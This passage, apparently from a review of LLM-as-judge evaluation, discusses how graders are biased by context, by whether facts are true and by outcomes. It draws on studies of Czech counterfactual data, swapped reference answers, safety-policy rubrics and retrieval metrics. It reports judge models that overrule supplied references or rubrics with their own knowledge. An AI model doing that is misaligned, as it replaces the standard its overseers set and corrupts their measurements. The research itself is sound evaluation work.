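*Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias* (Scopelliti, Min and colleagues, 2018) shares no author with the earlier papers. It reports two studies, one of 205 American adults and one of 109 business students, in which participants did the airport task after answering ten questions that measure how readily a person overlooks the situation. In one question, two colleagues toss a coin to decide who will present successful sales strategies and who will present failures, and participants say how confident they are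 that the colleague presenting successes sells more. In both studies, people who overlooked the situation in these questions also gave less weight to how much each manager had improved on the airport's record. The studies show that the error recurs, but they focus on who makes it, so they are less useful for estimating its average size.

The same team repeated the quizmaster experiment with money at stake. Three hundred people watched a contestant get one question out of ten right on a subject the quizmaster had chosen and prepared. They then bet on which of the two women would do better in a quiz on mythology, and the contestant did. Each extra point on the ten-question measure raised the odds of betting on the quizmaster by 32%.

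In *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026) report a separate, preregistered test. They recruited 926 people to act as hiring managers and showed them letter grades from a mathematics test. One group saw grades from B− to B+, while another saw the same three bands relabelled A− to A+. Both groups guessed nearly the same score boundaries for the three bands, so they seem to have understood that the As were no harder to earn. Yet the managers who saw As estimated higher test scores and offered higher wages. Pu and colleagues suggest that these managers assumed the candidates came from a stronger pool, which is close to the admissions officer's defence. The paper is preliminary, and the managers did not see an average grade that they could have subtracted.

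All these evaluators were judging people, and a grader might not think a language model has a lasting character to credit. *On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias* reports three further studies in which participants had full information about the situation. The bias extended to inanimate objects and persisted when avoiding it required only a simple subtraction.

### Showing only the difference

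If evaluators are bad at subtracting the average grade from an applicant's grade, someone else can do the subtraction and show them only the difference. Swift told Quartz, for *The psychological phenomenon that skews college admissions and hiring*, that the bias exists "unless you only see the relative numbers". None of the four studies in the 2013 paper tested this, and the article does not describe an experiment that did. The claim is still plausible, because two applicants who are both 0.3 above average look the same when their grades are hidden.

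Showing the difference *next to* the raw figures is a weaker remedy. The admissions staff had it on every application and still made only about half the discount. Scopelliti and colleagues had more success with investment funds. One fund had lost money but beaten the market, and the other had made money but lagged behind it. When the people most prone to the bias saw only the raw results, they rated the manager who beat the market 0.88 points lower than the other on a five-point scale. When a table also showed each fund's result minus the market's, they rated that manager 0.30 points higher, a gap that was not statistically significant. The people least prone to the bias preferred the manager who beat the market by about 0.8 points whether or not they saw the difference.

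Replacing the raw grade with a relative one discards useful information when an applicant's situation is evidence of ability. For example, an average student at a very selective college may be stronger than a good student elsewhere. American law schools have a middle option, a service that shows where an applicant's grade falls among those of other applicants from the same college. Swift and colleagues ask whether this service leads to better decisions but have no data on it.

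Nobody publishes an average to subtract for language models, so a developer would have to calculate one for each context by running several models on it. Suppose that graders give the models' reasoning an average of 4.5 out of 5 when the models are given a tidy bridge sheet and 3 when they are given a messy one. A new model that scores 4 with the tidy sheet is then half a point below average, and one that scores 3.5 with the messy sheet is half a point above. The comparison is fair only if the same models are used for both averages, for the same reason that the colleges had to be equally good. It also assumes that a good sheet raises every model's score by about the same amount. If graders are swayed more when the reasoning is weak, as some of the essay markers were, subtracting an average will correct too much for strong models and too little for weak ones.

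## Model judges scoring sentences about true and false facts

A grader scoring faithfulness can ignore whether the context is true, unlike an admissions officer, who has to take a college's average grade into account. If marks fall when the facts are false, either the models wrote less faithful sentences or the grader let truth affect the mark. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much less faithful the models become, and also collected unusually good evidence about the graders.

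### One fact in three versions

Material that contradicts what a model learned in training creates a *context–memory conflict*. The model may follow the material or "correct" it. To see how often this happens, Kochelka and colleagues had nine models write sentences from small sets of *triples*, which are facts in the form subject, relation, object. The triples came from questions and answers about Czech and Slovak topics, on the theory that models know less about local facts than about famous ones.

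Each set of triples had up to three versions:

- *Factual*: the facts as they stand. The Battle of White Mountain took place in 1620.
- *Counterfactual*: a program replaced subjects and objects at random with others of the same type, such as a date with a date. One set put the battle in 2013.
- *Fictional*: the replacements were names that language models had invented. An invented battle might take the place of the real one.

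The counterfactual version puts the battle in 2013, so a sentence that gives that date is faithful and deserves a 5 out of 5. Llama 4 Scout, one of the nine models, wrote 1620 instead, which is true but unfaithful to that version. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he hadn't been born yet.

The models produced 102,492 outputs in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language with about 25,000 speakers. Judges scored each output from 1 to 5 and were told emphatically to treat every triple as true and never to penalize implausibility. One worked example in their instructions gives full marks to a sentence that calls the northernmost Czech national park "the main railway station building in Prague".

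Four members of the team also marked 648 outputs by hand. They used 540 of these to refine the judges' instructions and marked the other 108 only after the instructions were final. Because most outputs would have earned a 5, they chose a varied sample, with equal numbers for each input type and language and a spread of scores from an early run of one judge. They marked without seeing that judge's scores or the models' names. They did see the data, which they needed to judge faithfulness, so they could often tell that a fact was false. Each output has one final mark rather than several independent ones. None of the four spoke Upper Sorbian, but it is close enough to Czech and Slovak that they could check the facts.

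### Two judges, two penalties

All three versions existed for 912 sets of facts, so the team could compare scores on the same sets. The table shows how far the average scores from two judges, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, fell between factual and counterfactual data. Fluency was a separate score for how natural the sentences sounded.

| Fall in average score, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview |
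|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.049 | 0.177 |
| Fluency | 0.071 | 0.198 |

Both judges scored the same sentences, so the difference between 0.049 and 0.177 cannot come from the models that wrote them. The team would have reported an effect more than three times as large if it had used only DeepSeek as the judge. They thank the paper's reviewers for prompting them to use a better judge.

The judges also labelled the errors they found, and the team sorted these by whether the writing model had itself classified the data as factual or counterfactual. For the two largest writing models, DeepSeek reported unsupported information in 3.2% of outputs about data classified as factual and 10.7% of outputs about data classified as counterfactual. Kimi reported 0.6% and 0.7%. DeepSeek's figures alone would look like models drawing on memory when they doubt their material, but Kimi's two figures barely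 differ.

An ordinary validation might not have exposed the problem. On the 540 outputs, 80.9% of DeepSeek's scores were within one point of the human mark. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.555, against 0.712 for Kimi. On the 108 fresh outputs, Kimi stayed at 0.711 and DeepSeek dropped to 0.350, which was a much clearer warning. But a low kappa shows only that a judge makes many errors, and those errors create a penalty only if they fall unequally on true and false data.

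### A gap that changes with the data

A researcher can answer that question by calculating the judge–human gap separately for each input type. Across the 648 outputs, Kimi scored those about factual data 0.35 points higher than the humans did, those about fictional data 0.25 higher and those about counterfactual data 0.16 higher.

Since the judge's score is the human score plus the gap, its penalty for counterfactual data is

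judge's penalty = human penalty + (0.35 − 0.16) = human penalty + 0.19

If the humans gave both factual and counterfactual outputs an average of 4.00, Kimi's averages would be 4.35 for factual outputs and 4.16 for counterfactual ones. Anyone who saw only Kimi's averages would conclude that false data make models 0.19 points less faithful, even though the humans scored both kinds of output equally.

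The error in this conclusion can't be detected from the judge's scores alone. The shift affects every comparison between the two kinds of data, so it appears for good and bad models alike, and a larger test only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. The conclusion also matches an explanation that is sometimes correct, since Llama did change 2013 back to 1620.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows that even a small bias of this kind can reverse a result. Suppose a company changes its product and the share of good outputs rises from 63% to 65%. A judge wrongly passes 5% of each version's bad outputs, but it correctly passes 90% of the old version's good outputs and only 87% of the new version's.

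- Old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- New version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A real gain of 2 percentage points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. If the judge had passed 90% of the good outputs from both versions, the measured gain would have shrunk only to 1.7 points. Schultzberg recommends collecting human marks on outputs from both versions to estimate or limit the bias, as the Czech team in effect did. Adding more judges is less certain to help. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that different judges tend to disagree with human votes on the same items, and that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

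The 0.19 gap is uncertain. Each input type has only 216 marked outputs, and the published disagreement rates imply a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the gap is about two standard errors from zero. It also doesn't show whether Kimi or the human graders are at fault. Kimi may favour factual data, or the humans may have known that a battle in 2013 was a deliberate trap and been generous to models that avoided it.

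The bias in the full data is probably smaller than the 0.19 found in the hand-marked sample, because that sample probably contains an unusual number of flawed outputs. In the full data, 70.1% of outputs got a 5 from both judges, and a human will usually give a plainly perfect sentence a 5 too, which leaves no gap. Subtracting 0.19 from the full-data penalty of 0.049 would also imply that models are more faithful to false data than to true data, by 0.14 points, which is unlikely. Still, the bias could easily account for all of the 0.049. Kochelka and colleagues accordingly describe the effect on the models as small and "not cleanly separable from evaluator bias".

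They also tried telling the writing models to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false. This lowered the average score by only 0.012 points and did not shrink the penalty. If the models had often been departing from their data, the instruction should have helped.

### Does a judge mark down what it takes to be false?

Two checks on the 540 outputs make it less likely that Kimi scores sentences lower because it recognizes their facts as false.

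In one test, the team added a line to the judges' instructions stating whether the data were factual, fictional or counterfactual. DeepSeek became more lenient. Its average score rose by 0.148, with a rise of about 0.25 for counterfactual data and almost none for factual data. Its agreement with the humans fell to 0.499, compared with 0.592 under the old instructions and 0.568 when the team ran those a second time. The label might have made DeepSeek more accurate if it had been confusing false data with unfaithful sentences, but it seems to have led DeepSeek to excuse real errors along with the false facts. This is an early sign that labels can strongly affect a judge. Kimi's average score rose by 0.050, and its scores changed hardly more than they did when the team reran it without the added line.

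For the other check, each judge classified the sentences as factual, fictional or counterfactual, and neither did it well. DeepSeek labelled 44.7% of the counterfactual sentences factual, and Kimi labelled 44.4% of the factual ones counterfactual. Kimi had given lower scores to the sentences it classified as counterfactual than to those it classified as factual, 4.05 against 4.38. But the human scores for the same two groups were further apart, at 3.77 and 4.33. Kimi's scores were therefore about 0.28 points higher than the human scores for the sentences it classified as counterfactual, and only 0.05 higher for those it classified as factual.

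That is the reverse of the pattern for data that really were false. So Kimi's bias probably doesn't come from spotting a falsehood and marking it down. Something else about counterfactual data may be responsible, such as odd combinations of names that make a faithful sentence harder to recognize. However, the classification was a separate task, and a model's answer to a direct question may not reveal what influenced its scores.

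### Fluency scores without the data

The judge that scored fluency was not given the triples, so it could not compare a sentence with its source. It was given a list of the names and terms in them so that it would not count a Czech name in an English sentence as a mistake. It was also instructed to ignore truth, with the example that the Czech for "Prague is the highest mountain in Slovakia" is perfectly fluent and must get a 5. Fluency scores still fell for counterfactual data, by slightly more than faithfulness scores did.

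Some of this may be residual bias. Even when the data is hidden, a false claim is still visible in the sentence. A judge trained mostly on true or plausible text may score "Prague is the highest mountain" as bad Czech because the claim is unusual. This would be a halo effect like the one in the trainee teachers' marks, where spelling affected the mark for grammar.

The sentences may also be more awkward. Random replacement produces facts that nobody would need to express, such as a railway station building with "the property of being the northernmost", and even a good writer would struggle to make that sound natural. In Czech and Slovak, a new noun can also have a different gender from the old one. The endings of verbs and adjectives then have to change with it, which gives the models more chances to make real mistakes that the judge is right to mark down.

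Comparing the two judges helps a little in deciding between these readings. DeepSeek's fluency scores fell by 0.198 and Kimi's by 0.071 on the same sentences, so at least one judge must be wrong about how awkward the sentences are. Kimi's smaller fall could still be entirely justified. Both judges were stricter than the humans about fluency, Kimi by 0.50 points and DeepSeek by 0.72, and comparing those differences across input types would show more. A cleaner test would use only data in which a number or date had changed. Replacing 1620 with 2013 doesn't change the grammar, so any fall in fluency scores would have to be bias.

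### Judges that overrule the answer key

In the Czech and Slovak data, judges often had no firm knowledge for the false facts to contradict. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created much sharper conflicts in *Judging Against the Reference*. Thirteen judges decided whether an answer to a question matched a reference answer, which is about the simplest task for a judge. The team then replaced the reference with a wrong one and supplied answers that matched either the original or the replacement. A judge that followed instructions would grade against whichever reference it was given.

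Some swaps were plausible, such as one goalkeeper for another. Others were random, and the new reference only matched the original's general type, so the reference for a question about the best goalkeeper might be someone who never played football. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the judges lost on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
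|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answers were swapped. Half of the answers matched the reference and half did not, so a judge that rejected everything would have done equally well. Most of the drop came from judges rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference.

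One comparison makes it fairly clear that the judges lost accuracy because the references contradicted what they had learned in training. When Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the new reference, the loss almost disappeared, even though the reference was still wrong. Swapping in famous people also did more harm than swapping in obscure ones, and judges followed the reference more readily for facts that change quickly.

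Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the random SciQ swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2, although this helped somewhat with plausible swaps. Perhaps reasoning gives a judge more room to justify its own answer when the reference looks absurd.

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not solve the problem, which held among ordinary models of different sizes. But GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen did far better than the rest, so the failure is not universal. It is also rare when nobody has tampered with the references. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) manually checked 30 ordinary verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error. The judge had ignored the reference and relied on its own knowledge, but the question was ambiguous and the verdict was defensible.

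### Safety judges and unfamiliar rules

Judges can also fail to follow a rule they are given. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, three of them built for the task, on deciding whether a user's request to a chatbot is safe. They varied both the background information and the definition of "unsafe".

The test of background information used 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, close to when training ended for many of the judges. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe requests a judge catches with the share of the requests it flags that are actually unsafe. Explanations gave no consistent benefit for 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, about half of which required local knowledge.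 The team thinks most judges already had this knowledge. Judges left over 70% of their verdicts on these requests unchanged, which is not necessarily a fault, since an explanation shouldn't change a correct verdict.

The results for changed definitions are more troubling. Under one new policy, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sex was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information on sensitive topics was unsafe. On the multilingual requests, judges should have changed over 15% of their verdicts but changed about 5%. Removing the definition barely changed their accuracy under the original policy. A judge can therefore appear to follow a rubric when it is only applying another standard that happens to agree with the rubric.

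The judges could follow a strange rule. When the policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, most judged over 95% of a set of harmless sports texts correctly. They had difficulty when a rule clashed with what they had learned about safety. Under the same policy, the Claude models and Tiny Aya misjudged between 15% and 45% of requests that really were unsafe but had nothing to do with sport.

Alloula and colleagues then replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 2" and "category 1" and kept the definitions. Judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies. This suggests that the usual meaning of "unsafe" had been influencing them, and a word like "correct" in a rubric for reasoning could have the same effect. Neutral labels don't reliably fix the problem, though, because judges may change the wrong verdicts. When the multilingual test included the chatbots'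 replies, balanced accuracy under the stricter policy fell from 68.4% with the usual labels to 49.4% with the neutral ones.

### From faithfulness to reasoning

None of these experiments scored reasoning. On the wrong bridge sheet, a faithfulness score like the one in the Czech study would measure only whether the model copied the 30-tonne limit and the two weights correctly. A model can copy all three numbers and still add the weights wrongly, so a high faithfulness score isn't evidence that its steps are sound. A low score is more informative, because a model that misreads the sheet has made an error in its first step. But a low score caused by the judge's bias isn't evidence that the model made an error.

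Faithfulness is easy to separate from truth, because a judge only has to compare a sentence with a few facts, and the instructions explained at length that truth should not affect the score. If truth still influenced the scores, it could well influence a mark for "soundness", which is harder to define. In reasoning, a false premise also usually leads to a false conclusion, which gives the judge a second thing to object to.

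The effect may be smaller here. A judge can confirm that 18 and 5 make 23 without any opinion about the bridge, but it can't check a safety verdict the same way. It is also unlikely to have learned the weight limit of one particular bridge, and judges mostly followed supplied material when they had little knowledge that could contradict it. The risk is greater with figures that appear often in every model's training data, such as the boiling point of water or the usual dose of a common drug. A model that reasons perfectly from a sheet with the wrong dose may get a low mark from a judge that has learned the right one, even if the judge has no reference answer.

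Comparing the gaps between judge and human scores would work for reasoning too. Researchers could give the same models true and false fact sheets, have humans and model judges score only the reasoning steps, and see whether the gap differs between the sheets. This would still miss any bias that the human markers share.

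## Telling a retrieval fault from a reasoning fault

The Czech study varied whether the facts were true. In most products, the context instead varies in how much it contains, because a search doesn't always find the right passage. When scores rise with better context, a developer has to work out whether the rise came from the search or the model.

### One model, four sets of notes

Qorbani, Paynabar and Moghaddam (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to See and Guide*, studied an assistant for people learning a practical task, such as changing a circuit breaker, while wearing an augmented-reality headset. GPT-4o answers the learner's questions like an instructor. The team took 625 questions from recorded sessions and had GPT-4o answer each one four times, with more information each time. At first it had only the type of task, the approximate duration and the conversation so far. The team then added the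 usual steps of the task, then the step the learner had reached, and finally a list of the learner's hand movements, such as "grab screw".

A judge scored the four answers side by side from 0 to 5. The mean overall score rose from 2.69 with the least information to 4.41 with the most. Marks for correctness, completeness, contextual relevance and clarity also rose. Qorbani and colleagues conclude that such context "substantially enhances the reasoning and response quality" of assistants. But the answers were short and had no written steps, so the judge scored the quality of the answers, not the reasoning.

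All three explanations of a rising score fit this result. The answers may really have improved, because an assistant that knows which screw the learner is holding can give more useful advice.

The attribution error applies here too, because GPT-4o wrote all four answers and only its notes changed. The judge always saw the full notes, so, like the grader with the corrected bridge sheet, it had information the model lacked. Its instructions reserved a 5 in contextual relevance for answers "fully grounded in the provided context/hand actions", but GPT-4o wrote three of the four answers without receiving the hand movements. A low mark for those three partly reflects what the team withheld.

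The rise in clarity scores looks most like a halo effect, because an assistant can write a clear sentence without a list of hand movements. But the instructions described a clarity score of 1 as "vague", and an assistant that doesn't know which step the learner is on can hardly avoid being vague.

Human ratings also rose, but only from 3.48 to 4.39, just over half of the judge's 1.72-point rise. The judge's ratings were 0.79 points below the human ratings with the least information and 0.02 points above them with the most. The judge may have penalized answers for thin notes. Or it may give low marks more readily than people do, which would produce a wide gap for any weak answer, regardless of the notes. The human raters also saw the full notes, so their smaller rise could still include some of the same bias.

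Two automatic measures of how closely the answers resembled the real instructor's replies barely changed; one of them, BERTScore, went from 0.54 to 0.51. Qorbani and colleagues reasonably reply that such measures can underrate a correct answer that is worded differently. They also repeated the scoring with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as judges and got the same upward pattern, but judges that share a bias would also agree.

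To separate the explanations, the team would have had to show the judge the same answer with different notes, or have someone rate clarity without any notes.

### Swapping the documents under a fixed argument

Dhole, Shu and Agichtein (2024), in *ConQRet*, came closer to such a test by damaging the documents and the writing separately. They started with arguments that experts had written for a debate website, on topics such as vaccination, and the web pages the experts had cited. To damage the documents, they replaced up to 75% of the pages with irrelevant ones from other topics. To damage the writing, they had GPT-4o replace 5 or 20 of an argument's sentences (the average argument had 32) with statements that contradicted both the original sentence and its source.

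Two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored the relevance of the documents, the *groundedness* of the argument (how well the documents support it) and its quality. If a judge kept the three apart, its scores would move like this:

| Score | Irrelevant documents added | Fabricated sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the documents | Falls | Stays the same |
| Groundedness | Falls | Falls |
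| Argument quality | Stays the same | Falls |

Groundedness should respond to both changes because it measures the fit between the argument and the documents. The fabricated sentences should also lower quality because they damage the argument itself. In one example, a sentence about deadly TikTok challenges begins with "at least six deaths" but then states that there have been no fatalities.

The most informative cell is the argument-quality score with irrelevant documents. The argument is the same word for word, so any systematic drop in its score comes from the judge.

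As intended, the relevance scores fell as irrelevant documents were added and were unaffected by the fabricated sentences. However, they couldn't distinguish small differences in the number of irrelevant documents. Groundedness and quality scores both fell as the number of fabricated sentences rose from 0 to 5 to 20, and GPT-4o was the more reliable judge of groundedness. In the informative cell, GPT-4o's quality scores changed less than Gemini's when the documents changed, so Gemini was more likely to mark down the same argument because of the accompanying documents.

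This is the halo pattern, and it appears on a criterion fairly close to reasoning, since the 15 aspects of quality included whether the premises support the conclusion. Some of the movement may not be an error, though, because another aspect was whether the premises deserve to be believed, and being unable to find their source is some reason to doubt them. Both judges are two years old, and newer ones may do better.

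Some prompts also made the groundedness score less sensitive to false statements. When the judge had to rate everything at once, the score fell only from 0.98 to 0.73 after 20 sentences were falsified. When the prompt asked for groundedness alone, it fell from 0.86 to 0.19. Combining the scores can't be the whole explanation, because with another prompt that asked for several scores, groundedness fell to zero. A single relevance score for the whole set of retrieved documents barely changed, from 0.92 to 0.91, when half of them were replaced with irrelevant ones. Scoring each document separately gave 0.55 before the replacement and 0.17 after, much closer to the true shares of relevant documents, 0.51 and 0.10.

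Dhole and colleagues also found that judges agreed more with people about argument quality when the judges rated the documents and groundedness first. Agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team treats this as an improvement in the judge, but the evidence may have influenced the human raters too. The comparison used only 25 arguments.

### Was there enough to answer from?

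A developer can also examine the context before looking at the answer. Joren and colleagues define sufficient context in terms of only the question and the context, so a labeller can apply the definition without knowing the right answer. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context is sufficient.

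Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, matched the human label for whether the context was sufficient in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. The team then used it to label questions in standard test sets. In MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient context. An overall accuracy score for that set therefore mixes performance on questions with sufficient context and questions without it.

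Sorting the results suggests where the fault lies:

- *Insufficient context, wrong answer*: the search failed, and the model should have said that it couldn't answer.
- *Sufficient context, wrong answer*: the model probably misread or failed to combine the facts.
- *Insufficient context, right answer*: the model guessed, remembered the answer or filled in a missing link.

The best models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think knowledge from training explains most of these right answers, but a guess on a yes-or-no question also has an even chance of being right. A grader may therefore credit the model with working out an answer it only guessed.

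The second category can include retrieval faults. The wrong bridge sheet is sufficient context and the answer "yes" is wrong, so the case counts as a reasoning fault. Joren and colleagues found this kind of conflict between the documents and the answer key when they reviewed such cases by hand. In a substantial number of the other cases, they found it hard to determine where the error came from.

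### Separate marks for the search and the model

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, go further and score the two components separately. One language model splits both the answer and the reference answer into claims, which are single statements that can be true or false. The same model then checks which claims follow from which text. The main measures are:

- *Claim recall*, for the search: the share of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved passages support.
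- *Faithfulness*, for the model: the share of the model's claims that the passages support.
- *Context utilization*, for the model: of the reference claims that the passages support, the share that the model included.
- *Noise sensitivity*, for the model: the share of its claims that are wrong but come from the passages.
- *Hallucination*, for the model: the share of its claims that are wrong and don't come from the passages.

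Suppose the reference answer for the bridge has three claims: the limit is 20 tonnes, the loaded lorry weighs 23 tonnes, and the lorry is not allowed to cross. The table shows how both methods classify two wrong answers, assuming the checker can add 18 and 5 and compare the total with the limit.

| | False sheet, sound steps | True sheet, load forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | Limit 30, loaded weight 23, may cross | Limit 20, loaded weight 18, may cross |
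| Context label | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Claim recall | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Faithfulness | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Context utilization | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Noise sensitivity | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Hallucination | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The claim measures distinguish these answers, but the context label doesn't. Low recall with perfect faithfulness suggests a fault in the sheet, while low faithfulness despite perfect recall suggests a fault in the model. Noise sensitivity is misleading here because Ru and colleagues count it as a property of the model, but a model given only one sheet had no way to detect that the limit was false.

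The separation also depends on the checker doing the sum. Neither sheet states the total or the verdict, so a more literal checker would find support only for the limit. Both answers would then get 1 of 3 for faithfulness, and the sound one would lose marks for claims it had correctly worked out. These measures suit answers that restate their sources better than answers that reason from them.

Ru and colleagues tested every combination of two search methods and four models on 4,162 questions. BM25 is an older method that matches words, and E5-Mistral is a newer one that matches meaning. Switching to E5-Mistral raised claim recall from 74.0% to 83.5%. If the measures of the model depended only on the model, the switch should not have changed them.

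| Model | Faithfulness, BM25 | Faithfulness, E5-Mistral | Utilization, BM25 | Utilization, E5-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.9 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 88.4 | 92.7 | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| Llama3-70B | 93.2 | 95.9 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 92.0 | 95.2 | 54.9 | 55.2 |

Faithfulness rose for every model with the better search. GPT-4 gained 5 points, whereas it and Llama3-8B differed by only half a point when both used BM25. A developer who tested those two models with different search methods could easily misjudge which was more faithful. The models probably did become more faithful, because the better search left them fewer gaps to fill from memory.

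Context utilization hardly changed, and GPT-4 stayed clearly ahead. Context utilization is the better metric for comparing models because it counts only the useful facts that the search found. But it measures how many of those facts the model used, not how well the model reasoned.

Ru and colleagues checked their measures against human preferences on 280 pairs of answers. The correlation for overall quality was 0.62, compared with 0.70 between two human annotators. That supports using the measures to judge how good an answer is, but the annotators weren't asked whether retrieval or reasoning was at fault in a bad one.

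RAGChecker is still in use, for example in *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025).

### Changing the search and the reasoning separately

A more direct way to separate the two is to vary each while holding the other fixed. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) did this with 585 German questions about the world of a role-playing game. The game is so obscure that the model averaged only 1.3 out of 5 without any documents. To vary retrieval, the team split three books about regions of the game's world either into equal-length pieces or into sections with their headings. To vary reasoning, they made the model reason in German or English, let it choose the language, or turned its reasoning off.

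The judge always saw the question, the correct answer and the section the answer came from. When the model had to reason in German, switching its context to sections raised its average score from 3.41 to 3.70, a gain of 0.29 points. When it could choose its reasoning language, the same switch raised the average from 3.64 to 3.72, a gain of only 0.08. Subtracting one fixed amount for good context would therefore be wrong in at least one of these cases.

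The model with its reasoning turned off had the highest average score, 3.90. Each of these questions could be answered from one section, and the model apparently did best by just reading it. Treating the judge's score as a measure of reasoning would therefore give the top mark to a model that wrote out no reasoning.

Three human experts rated answers to another 30 questions that required combining several sections, without knowing which version had produced each answer. Among the versions with documents, the one with reasoning turned off tied for the lowest score, 2.78, while the one with free reasoning scored 3.01. The difference is small for 30 questions, but it suggests that a test of reasoning needs questions the documents don't answer outright.

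Even this design scores answers rather than reasoning steps. In *LRBench and Judge-R1*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues criticize judge tests that ignore the context and the reasoning process. Their own test uses over 100,000 annotated cases from medicine, law and academic reviewing to measure how well judges assess reasoning over long contexts.

### When the right answer is to decline

If the bridge sheet gives no weight limit, the best answer is that the sheet doesn't settle the question. Some recent tests score this kind of answer separately. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tells models to answer only from the context and to write "I don't know" if it is insufficient, and a judge then sorts the answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know". *Expect the Unexpected* (2025) tests models on financial documents that are damaged, irrelevant or missing. Almost all the models were better at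 declining when they had the wrong document than when they had none, as after a failed upload. A single score for "handling bad context" would not have shown this difference.

These tests only work if the judge recognizes a good refusal. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, introduced ContextualJudgeBench to test judges on material of this kind. It has 2,000 pairs of responses, some answering questions from documents and others summarizing them, and the judge has to pick the better response in each pair. There are four criteria, in a fixed order:

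1. Refusal: did the model decline when it should have, and only then?
2. Faithfulness: does the response agree with the context?
3. Completeness: does it include everything needed?
4. Concision: does it avoid unnecessary material?

A later criterion matters only if the responses tie on the earlier ones. If the sheet gives no weight limit, "I can't tell from this" beats a detailed and confident "no". If the sheet is complete, a long answer that gets the limit right beats a short one that misreads it. This order prevents a pleasant style from making up for a claim the context doesn't support.

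*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that most of the open-weight models and reward models tested (reward models score outputs during training) did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Many preferred shorter responses, so they did well on concision and badly on completeness. They also frequently preferred an attempted answer over a refusal when the context was insufficient. A grader with this preference hides a failed search because it scores a model that guesses above one that refuses.

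This is weak evidence about whether judges can follow the order when told to. For the open-weight models, the test compared the probabilities each model assigned to the responses, which shows a preference but not how well the model applies a rubric. The method may also explain part of the preference for short responses, since every extra word lowers a text's probability unless the calculation corrects for length. Further training on examples of good and bad responses improved the results in most categories, and a model with only 8 billion parameters performed best. But some of those examples came from ContextualJudgeBench, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar material.

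## Correct answers that hide invalid reasoning

Good context can also raise a mark for reasoning indirectly, by making a correct answer more likely. A grader who sees a correct answer may forgive faulty steps or not look for them. Suppose the bridge sheet has an extra line that bans this lorry with its usual load. The model copies the verdict and writes, "The lorry weighs 18 tonnes and is also carrying a load, so it is over the 20-tonne limit. No." The answer is correct, but the reasoning is invalid because the model never checks how heavy the load is, and a 1-tonne load would leave the lorry under the limit.

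Psychologists call a similar error *outcome bias*. It means rating a decision by how it turned out, even though the outcome adds nothing to what the rater already knows about the decision's quality.

### The same operation with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died.

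The students knew the same odds as the physician, so the outcome was no evidence of whether the decision was sensible. Although the instructions reminded them to rate the quality of the thinking, they gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The true effect may be larger, because each student saw both versions of every case and many repeated their earlier rating from memory.

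Baron and Hershey asked the last eight of their twenty students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Those seven still showed the bias, as did all four students who believed they had ignored the outcomes. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, found an effect in the same direction.

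"Quality of thinking" is closer to reasoning than most of the criteria in the marking studies. But whether five more years of life are worth an 8% risk of death depends partly on personal preference, and a rater with no firm view may judge the decision by its outcome. Raters have less room to do this when they grade a mathematical solution.

### Four ways to spoil a solution

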